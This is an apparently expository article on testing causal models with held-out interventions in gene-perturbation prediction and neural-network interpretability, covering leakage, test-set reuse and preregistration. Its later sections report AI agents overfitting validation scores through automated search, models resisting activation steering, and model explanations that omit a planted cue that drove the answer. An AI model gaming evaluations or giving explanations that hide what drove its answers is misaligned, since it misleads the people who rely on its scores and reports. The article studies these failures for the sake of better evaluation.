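# Held-out interventions: testing causal claims on experiments never used in fitting

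## Interventions as tests, and what it means to hold some back

A causal model predicts what will happen when someone deliberately changes part of a system. Such a change is called an intervention. For example, a biologist might switch off a gene, a central bank might raise its interest rate, or an engineer might overwrite some of the numbers inside a running neural network. Comparing the prediction with the outcome tests the model, provided the outcome wasn't used to build it. Researchers therefore build the model on some interventions and reserve others, called held-out interventions, only for testing it.

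Holding back interventions extends the machine learning habit of scoring a model on examples kept out of its training data. Most of the argument over how to do it comes from two fields. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network computes its answers, and they test an explanation by altering the network's internals. Researchers in gene-perturbation prediction try to forecast how cells respond when an experimenter switches genes off or on. Researchers in both fields disagree about how strictly interventions must be held back, and in particular about whether a held-out set still measures generalisation once researchers have started using its scores to choose a model.

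### Why ordinary data cannot test a causal claim

X and Y are two variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the forward model, X causes Y. X follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is also normal, is independent of X and has variance 0.36. In the reverse model, Y causes X. Y follows the normal distribution, and X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise is normal, is independent of Y and has variance 0.36.

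Under the forward model, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. The reverse model gives the same figures with X and Y swapped. Since means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, the two models generate data with the same distribution, and no sample, however large, is evidence for one over the other. For a new record with X equal to 2, both predict a mean of 1.6 for Y.

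Suppose an experimenter forces X to be 2. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, write this kind of intervention as do(x), which sets X from outside and leaves the rest of the system untouched. By their definition, X causes Y if the distribution of Y under do(x) differs for at least two values of x. The forward model predicts an average Y of 1.6, because Y still follows from X. Under the reverse model, Y doesn't depend on X, so forcing X to 2 only overrides the rule that made X depend on Y, and the average of Y stays at 0. Repeating the experiment often enough to average out the noise can therefore distinguish the two models, which a million ordinary records could not do.

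Ordinary data can still carry some causal information if we make assumptions about the form of the relation, and much of the paper by Mooij and colleagues is about this exception. If the relation is curved, or the noise is not normal, the shape of the scatter can reveal which variable is the cause. On a benchmark of real cause-and-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature at weather stations, one of the best methods picked the right direction 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing.

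The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the general point before these benchmarks existed. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and argues that purely observational information cannot answer questions about interventions. For example, a shop cannot work out from past sales figures alone what will happen if it doubles a price, because customers will react to the change.

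Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) quantify the resulting risk in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Suppose that, of all the models that fit the observed data perfectly, the two that differ most disagree on 40% of interventions. Any model a learner chooses must have disagreements with those two that add up to at least 40%, so it disagrees with one of them on at least 20%. Since either could be the true model, the learner risks being wrong on at least 20% of interventions. More data of the same kind does not reduce this risk when the two models disagree about situations that ordinary data never contain.

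They also show the problem in trained networks. The task used images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink, whose hue tracked the size of the digit. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, learned from 60,000 examples and made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited single digits. The networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which labels based on hue disagreed with the shape-based labels.

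### Why the intervention must also be new

Suppose the forward model is true, and an experimenter sets X to 2, finds that Y averages 1.6, and gives this result to whoever is building a model. A lookup table with the single entry "X set to 2: 1.6" then passes the test "set X to 2", and so does the formula Y = 0.4X², because both were built using that result. Both fail when X is set to −1. The true average is then −0.8, but the formula gives +0.4 and the table has no entry.

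Even a new outcome can be a weak test if one can predict it without knowing what the intervention was. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, collected 9,996 comparisons between a treated group and a comparison group from 7,207 clinical trials. Koyun fitted a conventional machine-learning model to results posted before 2023 and tested it on later ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, its error was about a fifth lower than that of always predicting the average. But a second "blind" copy, fitted without any field that identified the treatment, did better. Koyun's measure, interventional skill, is 1 minus the ratio of the full model's mean squared error to the blind model's, and here it was −0.12. Claude Sonnet 5, a large language model, reached 0.20 from the trial protocols.

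The measure probably understates what knowledge of the drug contributes, because a trial's eligibility rules often contain clues to the class of drug. Still, the comparison is easy to make, and for genes and networks too, a held-out score means little without the score of a predictor that ignores the intervention.

### Fitting, selection and evaluation

Data on interventions can serve three purposes, and the rules for holding some back follow from keeping them apart.

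| Role | What it settles | Interventions it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | The values of a model's parameters, such as the 0.8 above | Development set |
| Selection | Which fitted model, setting, layer, metric or threshold to keep after seeing scores | Development set |
| Evaluation | How well the chosen model predicts | Held-out intervention set |

In machine learning, the development set usually means the training and validation data, and the held-out set means the test data. Authors sometimes swap "validation" and "test", so it is safer to go by how they used the data than by what they called it.

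Leakage is any route by which information about the held-out outcomes reaches fitting or selection. People rarely fit a model to the held-out set by accident, but leakage through selection is easier to overlook. A researcher who fits ten models, scores them all on the held-out interventions and reports the best has used the held-out outcomes to choose a model, even though they set none of its parameters. Trying an explanation at every layer of a network and keeping the layer with the best held-out score is leakage for the same reason.

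When experiments are scarce, researchers often rotate which ones they hold out. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) does this with a yeast experiment that measured the expression of 6,170 genes after gene deletions. The deletions form five blocks, and each block is held out in turn, so every deletion is used for evaluation at least once.

### Switching off genes

In a typical gene-perturbation experiment, biologists use the editing tool CRISPR to switch off a gene in a batch of cells. They then measure expression, or how much messenger RNA each gene produces in each cell. *MapPFN* (2026) describes the general prediction task, in which a model receives expression profiles from unperturbed cells and the outcomes of some perturbations in the same biological context. The model must predict the whole distribution of profiles after a perturbation whose outcome it was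 not given.

Datasets of gene interventions have become large. In *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024) list a commonly used one that has 1,158 interventions, 310,385 cells and 8,552 genes. They also warn that the interventions are imperfect. A gene may stay partly active after an attempted knockout, or the edit may affect other genes, and few studies check for these problems. A wrong prediction can therefore result from a faulty experiment rather than a faulty model.

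### Swapping activations in a network

The experimenter has far better control inside a neural network. An explanation of how the network works is a small causal model with a few named variables, and an alignment map matches each variable to the activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer) that stand for it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of how to test the explanation and map together. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and copies the activations that supposedly carry a variable, then runs it on a base input and overwrites the same activations with the copied values. This is called an interchange intervention. If the explanation is right, the network's output should match what the causal model gives for the base input when the variable is set to its value from the source input.

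Suppose a network receives a price, a quantity and a delivery fee, and returns the total bill. The proposed explanation is that it multiplies price by quantity to get the cost of the goods, then adds the fee. The alignment map assigns the cost of the goods to a group of activations in a middle layer. After the base's activations in that group are replaced with the source's, the output should be the source's cost of goods plus the base's fee.

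| Base input (price, quantity, fee) | Source input | Predicted output | Network's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 4, 5, 2 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 21 | Yes |
| 5, 2, 3 | 1, 6, 4 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 | Yes |
| 3, 3, 2 | 2, 7, 5 | 14 + 2 = 16 | 16 | Yes |
| 6, 1, 4 | 3, 4, 1 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 10 | No |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches, here 3/4 = 0.75. In the failed case, the network returned 10, the correct bill for the base input without the swap. On that input, information about the goods must have reached the output by some route outside the chosen activations.

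The network in this example could have perfect accuracy on ordinary bills and still have an IIA of 0.75, or even 0. Geiger and colleagues note that if base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, since the swap changes nothing.

Holding interventions back matters here because researchers often learn the alignment map from data. In distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues describe, an optimiser looks for a rotation of the activations under which the explanation fits. The search is guided by interchange interventions, so a score on those same interventions is weak evidence of how well the explanation fits new ones. Holding some back is also practical because interventions are plentiful, whereas in biology each one requires a laboratory experiment. A toy task in the same paper, with four input positions and three possible shapes in each,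 has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 pairings of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two.

### What can be held back

"Held out" can describe quite different tests. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats IIA and similar scores as averages over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and asks researchers to declare both. The claim a score supports depends on the interventions used. A high score supports a claim about mild disturbances if the tester swaps each variable of an explanation with probability 0.1, and a much stronger claim if the probability is 0.5. By the same reasoning, testing on new inputs with old interventions is different from testing on new interventions.

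The table lists what a test can make new, roughly from easiest to hardest for the model.

| What is new | Genes | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, under a familiar intervention | More cells with the same gene switched off | New bills, with the same activations swapped |
| Values | A gene turned down by half, when development data had it fully off | Sources whose goods cost far more than any in development |
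| Targets | A gene that nobody perturbed in development | Activations aligned with another variable, such as the fee |
| Combinations | Two genes off together, each familiar singly | Cost of goods and fee swapped together, from two sources |
| Kinds of intervention | Turning a gene up, after development on genes switched off | Setting activations to zero, after development on swaps |

The order is a rule of thumb, and new targets and new combinations can easily change places. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) fits a model on single-gene perturbations and tests it on pairs of those same genes. The model represents each gene only by an identifier, which carries no information about the gene's function or its relation to other genes. It therefore has no basis for predicting the effect of perturbing a gene that was never a target in training, which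 makes new targets harder for this model than new pairs of familiar ones. The paper makes no claim about new targets.

Pairs also make it easy to hold out a target incompletely. If gene A appears in the development set only together with gene B, it is not really new. *Control-Anchored Residual Flow Matching Conditioned on Gene Geometry* (2026) avoids this problem on a widely used dataset of one-gene and two-gene activations by removing the chosen genes along with every condition that contains them.

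### How researchers have evaluated causal models

For a long time, most work on causal models did not test interventions. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 111 papers on causal modelling from five major computer science conferences and associated workshops between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 91 reported some evaluation. Among those 91, 74 used synthetic data and 61 used empirical data, which comes from systems that exist for some purpose other than research. Many papers used both.

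Structural measures, which compare the arrows in a learned causal graph with those in the true graph, were the most common and appeared in 50 papers. Another 29 papers used observational measures, which score predictions on ordinary data, and 21 of these used no other evaluation. Interventional measures appeared in 13 papers. Gentzel and colleagues recommend combining interventional measures with empirical data, which only 6 papers did.

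Their experiments suggest that the choice matters. On synthetic data, the number of wrong arrows in a learned graph correlated only very weakly with the error in its predictions about interventions. One wrong arrow can affect those predictions more than several others combined.

Scoring a model on the outcomes of interventions is a held-out test only if those outcomes were not used to fit the model. In Gentzel and colleagues' worked example, the algorithms learned from observational-style data on a large software system, and the researchers scored them on what happened when the system's settings were changed. If the algorithms had also learned from experiments, the researchers would have had to keep those experiments separate from the ones used for scoring.

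Practice in causal discovery, the branch that tries to recover causal graphs from data, had barely changed by 2024. Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers from 2019 to 2024 and concluded that "not much has changed" since the 2019 survey. They count a measure as interventional when it scores predictions about an unseen intervention. Only 9.1% of studies with simulated data and 7.5% of those with real data used such a measure. The shares in the 2019 survey work out at 15% (11 of 74) and 10% (6 of 61), but that survey covered a broader range of papers, so the drop may not be real. When a real dataset did contain interventions, researchers did not use interventional measures 89% of the time. *CausalArena* (September 2026) still described synthetic models as the dominant tool for evaluation at scale.

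Gene-perturbation work has moved further toward testing on held-out interventions, partly because it lacks an alternative. The real dataset that causal-discovery papers use most is a set of protein measurements from immune cells. It comes with an accepted graph, which Brouillard and colleagues blame for the field's reliance on structural scores. A newer dataset of 218,331 melanoma cells has no accepted graph. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025), *SCOUT* (2026) and *PACER* (2026) all use this newer dataset and score their models on unseen interventions.

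Interpretability researchers routinely intervene on networks, but they don't always state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found that five treated a validation score, such as how faithfully an explanation reproduces a network's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions needed to justify this. Three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts show that the habit exists in prominent work but not how common it is. The audit also did not record whether the papers had kept any interventions out of fitting and selection.

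## Why repeated use spoils an evaluation set

Suppose a held-out set contains n interventions, each with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the activity of gene B rises after a biologist switches off gene A. A model passes an intervention if it predicts the outcome correctly, and its score is the share it passes. Its true pass rate is the share it would pass over all the interventions from which researchers drew the set. Researchers can't observe the true rate, so they use the score to estimate it. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how they arrived at the model. This is clearest for models that only guess, because their true rate is exactly 50%.

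### One model, fixed in advance

If developers finish a single model before anyone looks at the held-out outcomes, those outcomes cannot influence it. Its chance of passing each randomly drawn intervention is then its true pass rate, p. Its average score over all the sets the researchers might have drawn is also p, so statisticians call the score unbiased.

Any one score can still miss p by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens:

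Pr(|score − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

Here ε is the size of the error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2n), a margin that the error exceeds at most one time in 20. This margin is 19 percentage points for 50 interventions and 4.3 points for 1,000.

The inequality holds for any model and any score that averages numbers between 0 and 1, including IIA, but it requires the interventions to be independent draws and the model to be independent of them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that the usual confidence interval around a held-out score depends on this independence, and that researchers often lose it because they rarely use a held-out set only once.

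### The best of many

Suppose every model guesses at random, and someone records the guesses before anyone sees an outcome. With 50 interventions, each model's score averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√50, or 7.1 points. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 63%, and the best of 100 averages about 68%. With 1,000 interventions, the standard deviation is only 1.6 points, and the best of 100 scores averages about 54%.

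Each of the 100 scores is unbiased on its own, but reporting the highest introduces bias because that score is usually inflated by luck.

We can extend Hoeffding's inequality to cover this case. The chance that at least one of k models misses by more than ε is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the result as

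Pr(at least one miss larger than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

Solving for ε shows that the possible error grows slowly with the number of models k, as √(ln k / n). For 100 models and 1,000 interventions, the 95% margin is 6.4 points, compared with 4.3 for one model. Researchers who fixed their models in advance and know how many they tried can use the wider margin, but a reader who sees only the winning model's score can't.

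The bias from picking the top scorer is usually smaller for real models than for independent guessers. Similar models tend to get lucky on the same interventions, so luck has less effect on which one scores highest, and a model far better than its rivals would have scored highest without luck. Even where the bias is large, picking the top scorer may be a sensible way to choose a model, but researchers then need other interventions to find out how good it is.

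### When each model depends on earlier scores

The slow growth in error depends on researchers fixing the models in advance. More often, they look at some scores and build the next model in response. The error can then grow much faster, as a simple voting trick shows.

A researcher scores k models that only guess on the held-out set. Whenever a model scores below half, the researcher reverses all its yes-or-no predictions, so a model that was right on 22 of 50 interventions is now right on 28. The researcher then builds a final model that predicts, for each intervention, whatever most of the k models predict after these reversals.

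1. Before flipping, a model's score is roughly normal, with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). Flipping turns each shortfall into an equal surplus, so the average score becomes 1/2 plus the average distance from 1/2. For a normal distribution that distance is √(2/π) standard deviations, which here equals 1/√(2πn). With n = 50 it is 5.6 points.
2. On any one held-out intervention, each model is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). The models guessed independently, so their votes are independent too.
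3. The number of correct votes averages k/2 + k/√(2πn), and its standard deviation is close to √k/2.
4. The majority is right when the number of correct votes exceeds k/2. The average is above that line by k/√(2πn), and dividing by √k/2 puts it √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations above.

The vote's expected score is therefore about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 50 models, the vote scores about 79% on 50 interventions and about 57% on 1,000. On fresh interventions it scores 50%, because the flips depended only on the old outcomes and carry no information about new ones.

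The table compares the vote with simply reporting the best guesser. Every model in it has a true pass rate of 50%.

| Models scored | Best of them, n = 50 | Vote, n = 50 | Best of them, n = 1,000 | Vote, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| 50 | 66% | 79% | 54% | 57% |
| 100 | 68% | 87% | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 73% | over 99% | 55% | 79% |

As long as the vote's false gain is small, it is roughly a third of √(k/n), so it grows with the square root of the number of models, k. The best guesser's false gain grows more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of k.

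Blum and Hardt proved that a version of this trick, which discards the low scorers instead of flipping them, produces an error of order √(k/n). In a simulation, they generated 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to compute the scores that a competition would publish. The vote appeared to improve steadily on those 4,000 labels but did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

People can do something similar without bad intentions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, weight each model's vote by its score and note that the result is close to common ways of combining models. A researcher who keeps the promising models and averages their predictions does much the same thing. Only the last step uses any scores, so a single round of feedback is enough to overfit the evaluation set.

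The union bound no longer protects us because the voting model depends on which held-out set was drawn. For any given model, some possible held-out sets would give it a score well above its true rate, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of drawing one of them. For a list of k models, the union bound adds up k such chances, but the voting model was not on the list. If the researcher had drawn different interventions, the scores would have been different, the researcher would have flipped different models, and the vote would have produced a different model. Whichever set the researcher draws, the procedure builds a model that scores too well on that set. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) attributes the failure of the classical confidence bounds to this lack of independence between the model and the held-out data.

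We can repair the argument by listing every model that the procedure might have produced. Each of the k guessers is either flipped or not, which makes 2ᵏ possible votes, or about 10¹⁵ when k is 50. The union bound holds for that list, but ln k becomes ln 2ᵏ, or about 0.69k, so the possible error grows like √(k/n). Feldman and colleagues call this "an exponential loss in k". Dwork and colleagues generalize the idea. If b bits can describe everything that earlier results revealed, the bound has to cover at most 2ᵇ situations. On this account, a held-out set becomes less reliable as its scores release information, which is why some algorithms for controlled reuse, such as Blum and Hardt's, publish a new score only when it clearly beats the last.

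Hiding the data does not remove the problem, because scores contain information about the data. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) make this point in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* about software teams whose developers never see the test examples. If the developers use feedback on one version to write the next, the new version depends on the test set. Drawing a fresh test set for every version would restore the simple bound, but the total data needed would grow slightly faster than the number of versions, and in biology each additional intervention requires another experiment.

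Yes-or-no outcomes are also the easiest to exploit, because learning that a prediction is wrong reveals the right answer, whereas with 1,000 possible answers it rules out only one. Feldman and colleagues show that the error any such attack can achieve shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, provided the attacker starts with no idea which answer is likely. An interchange-intervention test therefore has some protection if the network returns a number, such as the total bill, rather than "yes" or "no". The protection weakens if a researcher can narrow each outcome to two plausible values.

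The √(k/n) figure is the worst case for reuse, and ordinary researchers may overfit far less. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over one hundred machine learning competitions to find out how much overfitting happens in practice.

### Tuning and early stopping

Tuning is the most familiar way for information about held-out outcomes to reach a model. A researcher tries several values of a setting, such as the learning rate, and keeps the one with the best held-out score.

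Dwork and colleagues give tuning as a prominent example of adaptive reuse, alongside selecting input variables, deciding when to stop training and making judgement calls after seeing results. For variable selection, they cite Freedman's 1983 simulation. Freedman selected the variables that looked statistically significant in data with no real relationships, then ran a regression on them using the same data. The regression falsely showed significant relationships.

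*PertMind* (2026), which trains a language model on the responses of cells to drugs, shows one way to keep model selection separate from final evaluation. It assigned every sample by cell line before filtering or labelling, and set five cell lines aside for the final evaluation. It divided the rest 90:10 into training and validation data, and used only the validation data to select models, set thresholds and decide when to stop training.

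Early stopping is easy to overlook because it happens inside a single training run. The researcher saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and keeps the best one, so a run with 30 checkpoints involves a best-of-30 choice. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the resulting bias in 75 training runs of language models, using maths and common-sense questions. They repeatedly split the test questions at random into two halves, picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

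They also tried a rule that never used the correct answers. It picked the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the most common answer among all the checkpoints. The chosen checkpoint still scored 0.31 points higher on the questions used to choose it than on the others. Keeping the answers secret therefore reduces selection bias but does not necessarily remove it.

Choosing a checkpoint on the evaluation set does not always inflate the score. The 2026 paper *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, which studies language models' reports about their own behaviour, describes this practice as training on the test and instead uses cross-validation over 200 splits to choose checkpoints. The held-out scores matched the reported ones. In one case, two candidate checkpoints scored around 99%, within a point of each other, so choosing between them could barely raise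 the score.

### Choosing where to intervene

When a researcher tries an explanation at every layer of a network, k is the number of layers. Suppose there are 32 layers, the explanation is wrong at every layer, and each of 50 interchange interventions has a 50% chance of matching by luck. If the layers' results were independent, the best layer would have an IIA of about 65%. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still above 50%.

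The published examples mostly come from activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies how models resist such changes. For one model, the researchers ran all their experiments at two layers and kept the layer where resistance appeared more often. For another, they chose a layer that gave clearer examples of resistance. They acknowledge that choosing layers after seeing favourable outcomes could introduce bias, though they chose the second model's layer before running the main experiments on that model. Such a choice matters more for a claim about how common resistance is than for a claim that it exists.

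The number of candidates grows quickly when researchers can intervene at several layers at once. There are 201,376 ways to choose five layers from 32, for example. *TopoSteer* (2026) notes that an exhaustive search would have to score every subset of layers on held-out data. It avoids this search by predicting good layers from the examples already used to build the steering vector.

Other researchers search freely, but on separate data. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) scans every layer at two strengths, then tests nine layers at nine strengths each, all on a validation split. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects a block of five layers using transcripts from the training split. The paper discloses that this search used one of the steering methods it later compares, which gives that method a slight advantage.

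The same issue arises when researchers choose which of a network's internal features to switch off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares rankings of features with the effects of intervening on them. When both came from the same prompts, the paper treats their agreement as only descriptive. To test the rankings properly, the researchers selected features on some prompts and switched them off on others.

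### Changing the metric or the cases

A researcher can also change how the model is scored without changing the model. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight prediction methods, including simple baselines, on six datasets with five splits each. One of their metrics, precision, measures how many of the genes that a model ranks as most affected by a perturbation are truly among the most affected. The researcher has to choose how many genes to count. Going from 50 genes to 4,000, or to all available genes if there were fewer, changed the winning method in 26 of the 30 combinations of dataset and split. For their three other metrics, the winner changed in at most a third of cases.

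Part of the instability in precision comes from a flaw in common evaluation software, which copies one predicted profile many times and treats the copies as independent evidence. The choice of metric would matter even without this flaw. Panagopoulos and colleagues used six gene counts and four metrics, giving 24 possible rankings per split. They reported how the results varied, but a researcher who wanted a favourable result could report only one ranking. That researcher would then have used the held-out set to choose the metric, even if nobody had used it to choose the model.

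Dropping awkward cases has a similar effect. Suppose a model passes 32 of 50 interventions (64%). The researcher examines the 18 failures, decides that five of those experiments were faulty and removes them, which raises the score to 32 out of 45 (71%). The five may have been faulty, since gene edits often work only partly. But some of the 32 successes probably came from faulty experiments too, and nobody checked those. For a fair score, the researcher has to apply the same quality rule to every intervention without knowing which ones the model passed.

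Sometimes the metric itself drops cases. The version of precision that Panagopoulos and colleagues describe leaves out any perturbation for which a model predicts no significantly affected genes. Two models can therefore be scored on different perturbations, and a model can avoid losing points on difficult ones by predicting no significant effects.

### Pretraining on the same experiments

Many models are pretrained on very large datasets, often collected by someone other than the researcher who later tests the model. If a dataset includes the held-out experiments, the model has been fitted to their outcomes before the evaluation begins. Limiting reuse of the held-out set does not prevent this, because it can happen even if the researcher opens the set only once.

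Language models provide the clearest evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model that was given a programming problem from a public test. The model answered it, then wrote out the test's next four problems in order, with their solutions, and reproduced a misspelling, "examble". None of this text was in the input, so the model had almost certainly seen the test in training. The paper also measures such leaks in four models across 20 benchmarks.

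Benchmark creators can cause the problem by accident. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traces which datasets were used to train time series forecasting models, and describes a benchmark that tested models on three datasets already used to pretrain some of them. The benchmark's creators had struggled to work out what the models' training data contained.

There seems to be no published measurement of the same leak in gene-perturbation models, but it could occur because large public datasets are used for both pretraining and evaluation. *CytoWave* (2026) is a model pretrained on many perturbation datasets, with its evaluation datasets strictly excluded. Even when a dataset is excluded, its interventions may not be new to the model, because another laboratory may have switched off the same gene in similar cells. Whether that counts as leakage depends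 on the claim. In *PertMind*, for example, drugs and genes may appear in both the development and the evaluation data, which is acceptable because the claim concerns new cell lines.

### Automated search by AI agents

Researchers' time used to limit k, the number of models scored. AI agents can now write a model, submit it, read the score and try again thousands of times. With 1,000 held-out interventions, the best of 10,000 models that guess at random would score about 56%. A majority vote among the same 10,000, after reversing the predictions of those that scored below 50%, would score over 99%. An agent can benefit from feedback without using this voting method, because any search that keeps changes that raise the score uses information about the held-out outcomes.

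*cua-speedrun* (2026) asked a coding agent to find a method for estimating how well an AI model would do on 107 computer tasks from a run on only 32 of them. The agent worked with results from six models. Each method it proposed was fitted to five of them and scored on the sixth, in rotation, and the agent saw only the combined error. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00. One model is too few to establish the methods' true error, but the near-perfect validation score did not carry over to it. Rotating the models did not prevent this, because the agent saw the combined error every time and could adapt to all six.

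Agents that enter machine learning competitions have a similar weakness. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that these agents use one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final submission, which leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. It cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain is probably larger than a better validation set could achieve, because the experiment used the same test scores to choose the submission and to judge it.

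A gap between validation and test scores is therefore useful but imperfect evidence of overfitting. *FML-bench* (2026) subtracts an agent's improvement on the test data from its improvement on the validation data, and treats a positive gap as a sign of overfitting and a negative one as a sign that the test data are harder. Both can happen at once, so a gap near zero doesn't rule out overfitting.

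Overfitting also depends on what the agent can see and what it is told to aim for. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent reached a new best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents could not use. When the agents had neutral instructions and could see only their scores, they overfitted little.

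## The case for opening the set once

Adaptive reuse depends on feedback from held-out scores, so the strictest remedy is to allow no feedback. Researchers make every choice on the development set, write the choices down, and then read the held-out outcomes once.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues for this rule in interpretability. A researcher who tests an explanation of a network can vary the method, the layer and the threshold, and may stop as soon as a combination looks good. On this view, if a researcher drops one method after another until one passes, "the eventual success of one of them is not evidence".

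A pass on the held-out set after nine failures is still some evidence if the researcher reports all ten attempts and sets a stricter pass mark to allow for them. If the researcher opens the set only once, there are no earlier attempts to allow for.

### The procedure

1. Split the interventions by a fixed rule. A hash function turns each item's identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. Sorting the items by this number and cutting the list at set points gives the splits, so nobody can quietly move an awkward case from one split to another.
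2. Build the method on one part of the development set. Anything may change at this stage, including the method itself.
3. Settle the remaining choices, such as thresholds, on another part of the development set.
4. Freeze the model, the place to intervene, the metric, the controls, the sample size and the pass mark. The plan should also say which result is the main one and how to treat cases that can't be scored.
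5. Record the plan with a timestamp, preferably somewhere public. Researchers call this preregistration.
6. Run the frozen test once on the held-out set.
7. Report every result, including the misses. If a layer or method fails, don't replace it with another and test again on the same set.

The last step is the hardest to follow, because a failure often suggests an obvious fix. Researchers may pursue the fix, but they need new interventions to test it.

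### A test with a planted cause

Eftekharizadeh asked whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer or is only a plausible reason made up afterwards. To create a known cause, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 6.4% of cases for one model and under 2% for the other two. But a model might use the cue while producing its explanation and still not mention it, so the text alone couldn't show whether the explanation drew on the cue.

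Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for a direction in the models' activations that encodes which option the cue names. Eftekharizadeh ran each question twice, with the cue naming a different wrong option each time, and fitted a simple model to the differences in activations, with one effect per option. The fitted effects predicted the differences on other questions almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97.

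The intervention then changed the activations along this direction while the model was processing the request to explain its answer. One version erased the component in that direction, and the other replaced it with its value under the alternative cue. If the explanation depends on the cue, either change should shift the probabilities of the explanation's first word towards what they would be under the alternative cue. Eftekharizadeh measured this shift as a percentage of the shift produced by changing the cue itself.

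The hash rule put 202 questions in a development split, 298 in a selection split and 1,616 in a sealed test split, with question types in the same proportions in each. Eftekharizadeh's original method used a single direction for all the options. When it failed on the development split, Eftekharizadeh replaced it with the method that has one effect per option. The rules allowed this because the design was still open and no intervention had been run with the old method, but they would not have allowed it after a failure on the test split.

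Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the fitted effects best predicted the activations on the development split, without considering how well the intervention worked there, even on development data. This rule is stricter than necessary, since choosing the layer by its intervention effect on development questions and then testing it on sealed ones would also give an unbiased score. The rule may also have made a real effect harder to find. It picked layers 2 and 3, near the input, where the activations still closely reflect the words of the prompt, and the model may use the cue elsewhere. For this reason, Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as "not established" for the pathway tested, rather than as proof that explanations ignore the cue.

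The plan fixed the procedure for finding the direction, but not the direction itself. On the test split, Eftekharizadeh refitted the direction on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The fitting used only activations from ordinary runs, not the intervention effects being tested.

Each result also had to beat two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The other was fitted in the same way as the real direction, but with the option labels scrambled separately for each question, so it carried no information about which option the cue named. To pass, the real direction needed an effect clearly different from zero, and the ratio of each control's effect to the real direction's had to be below one half, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

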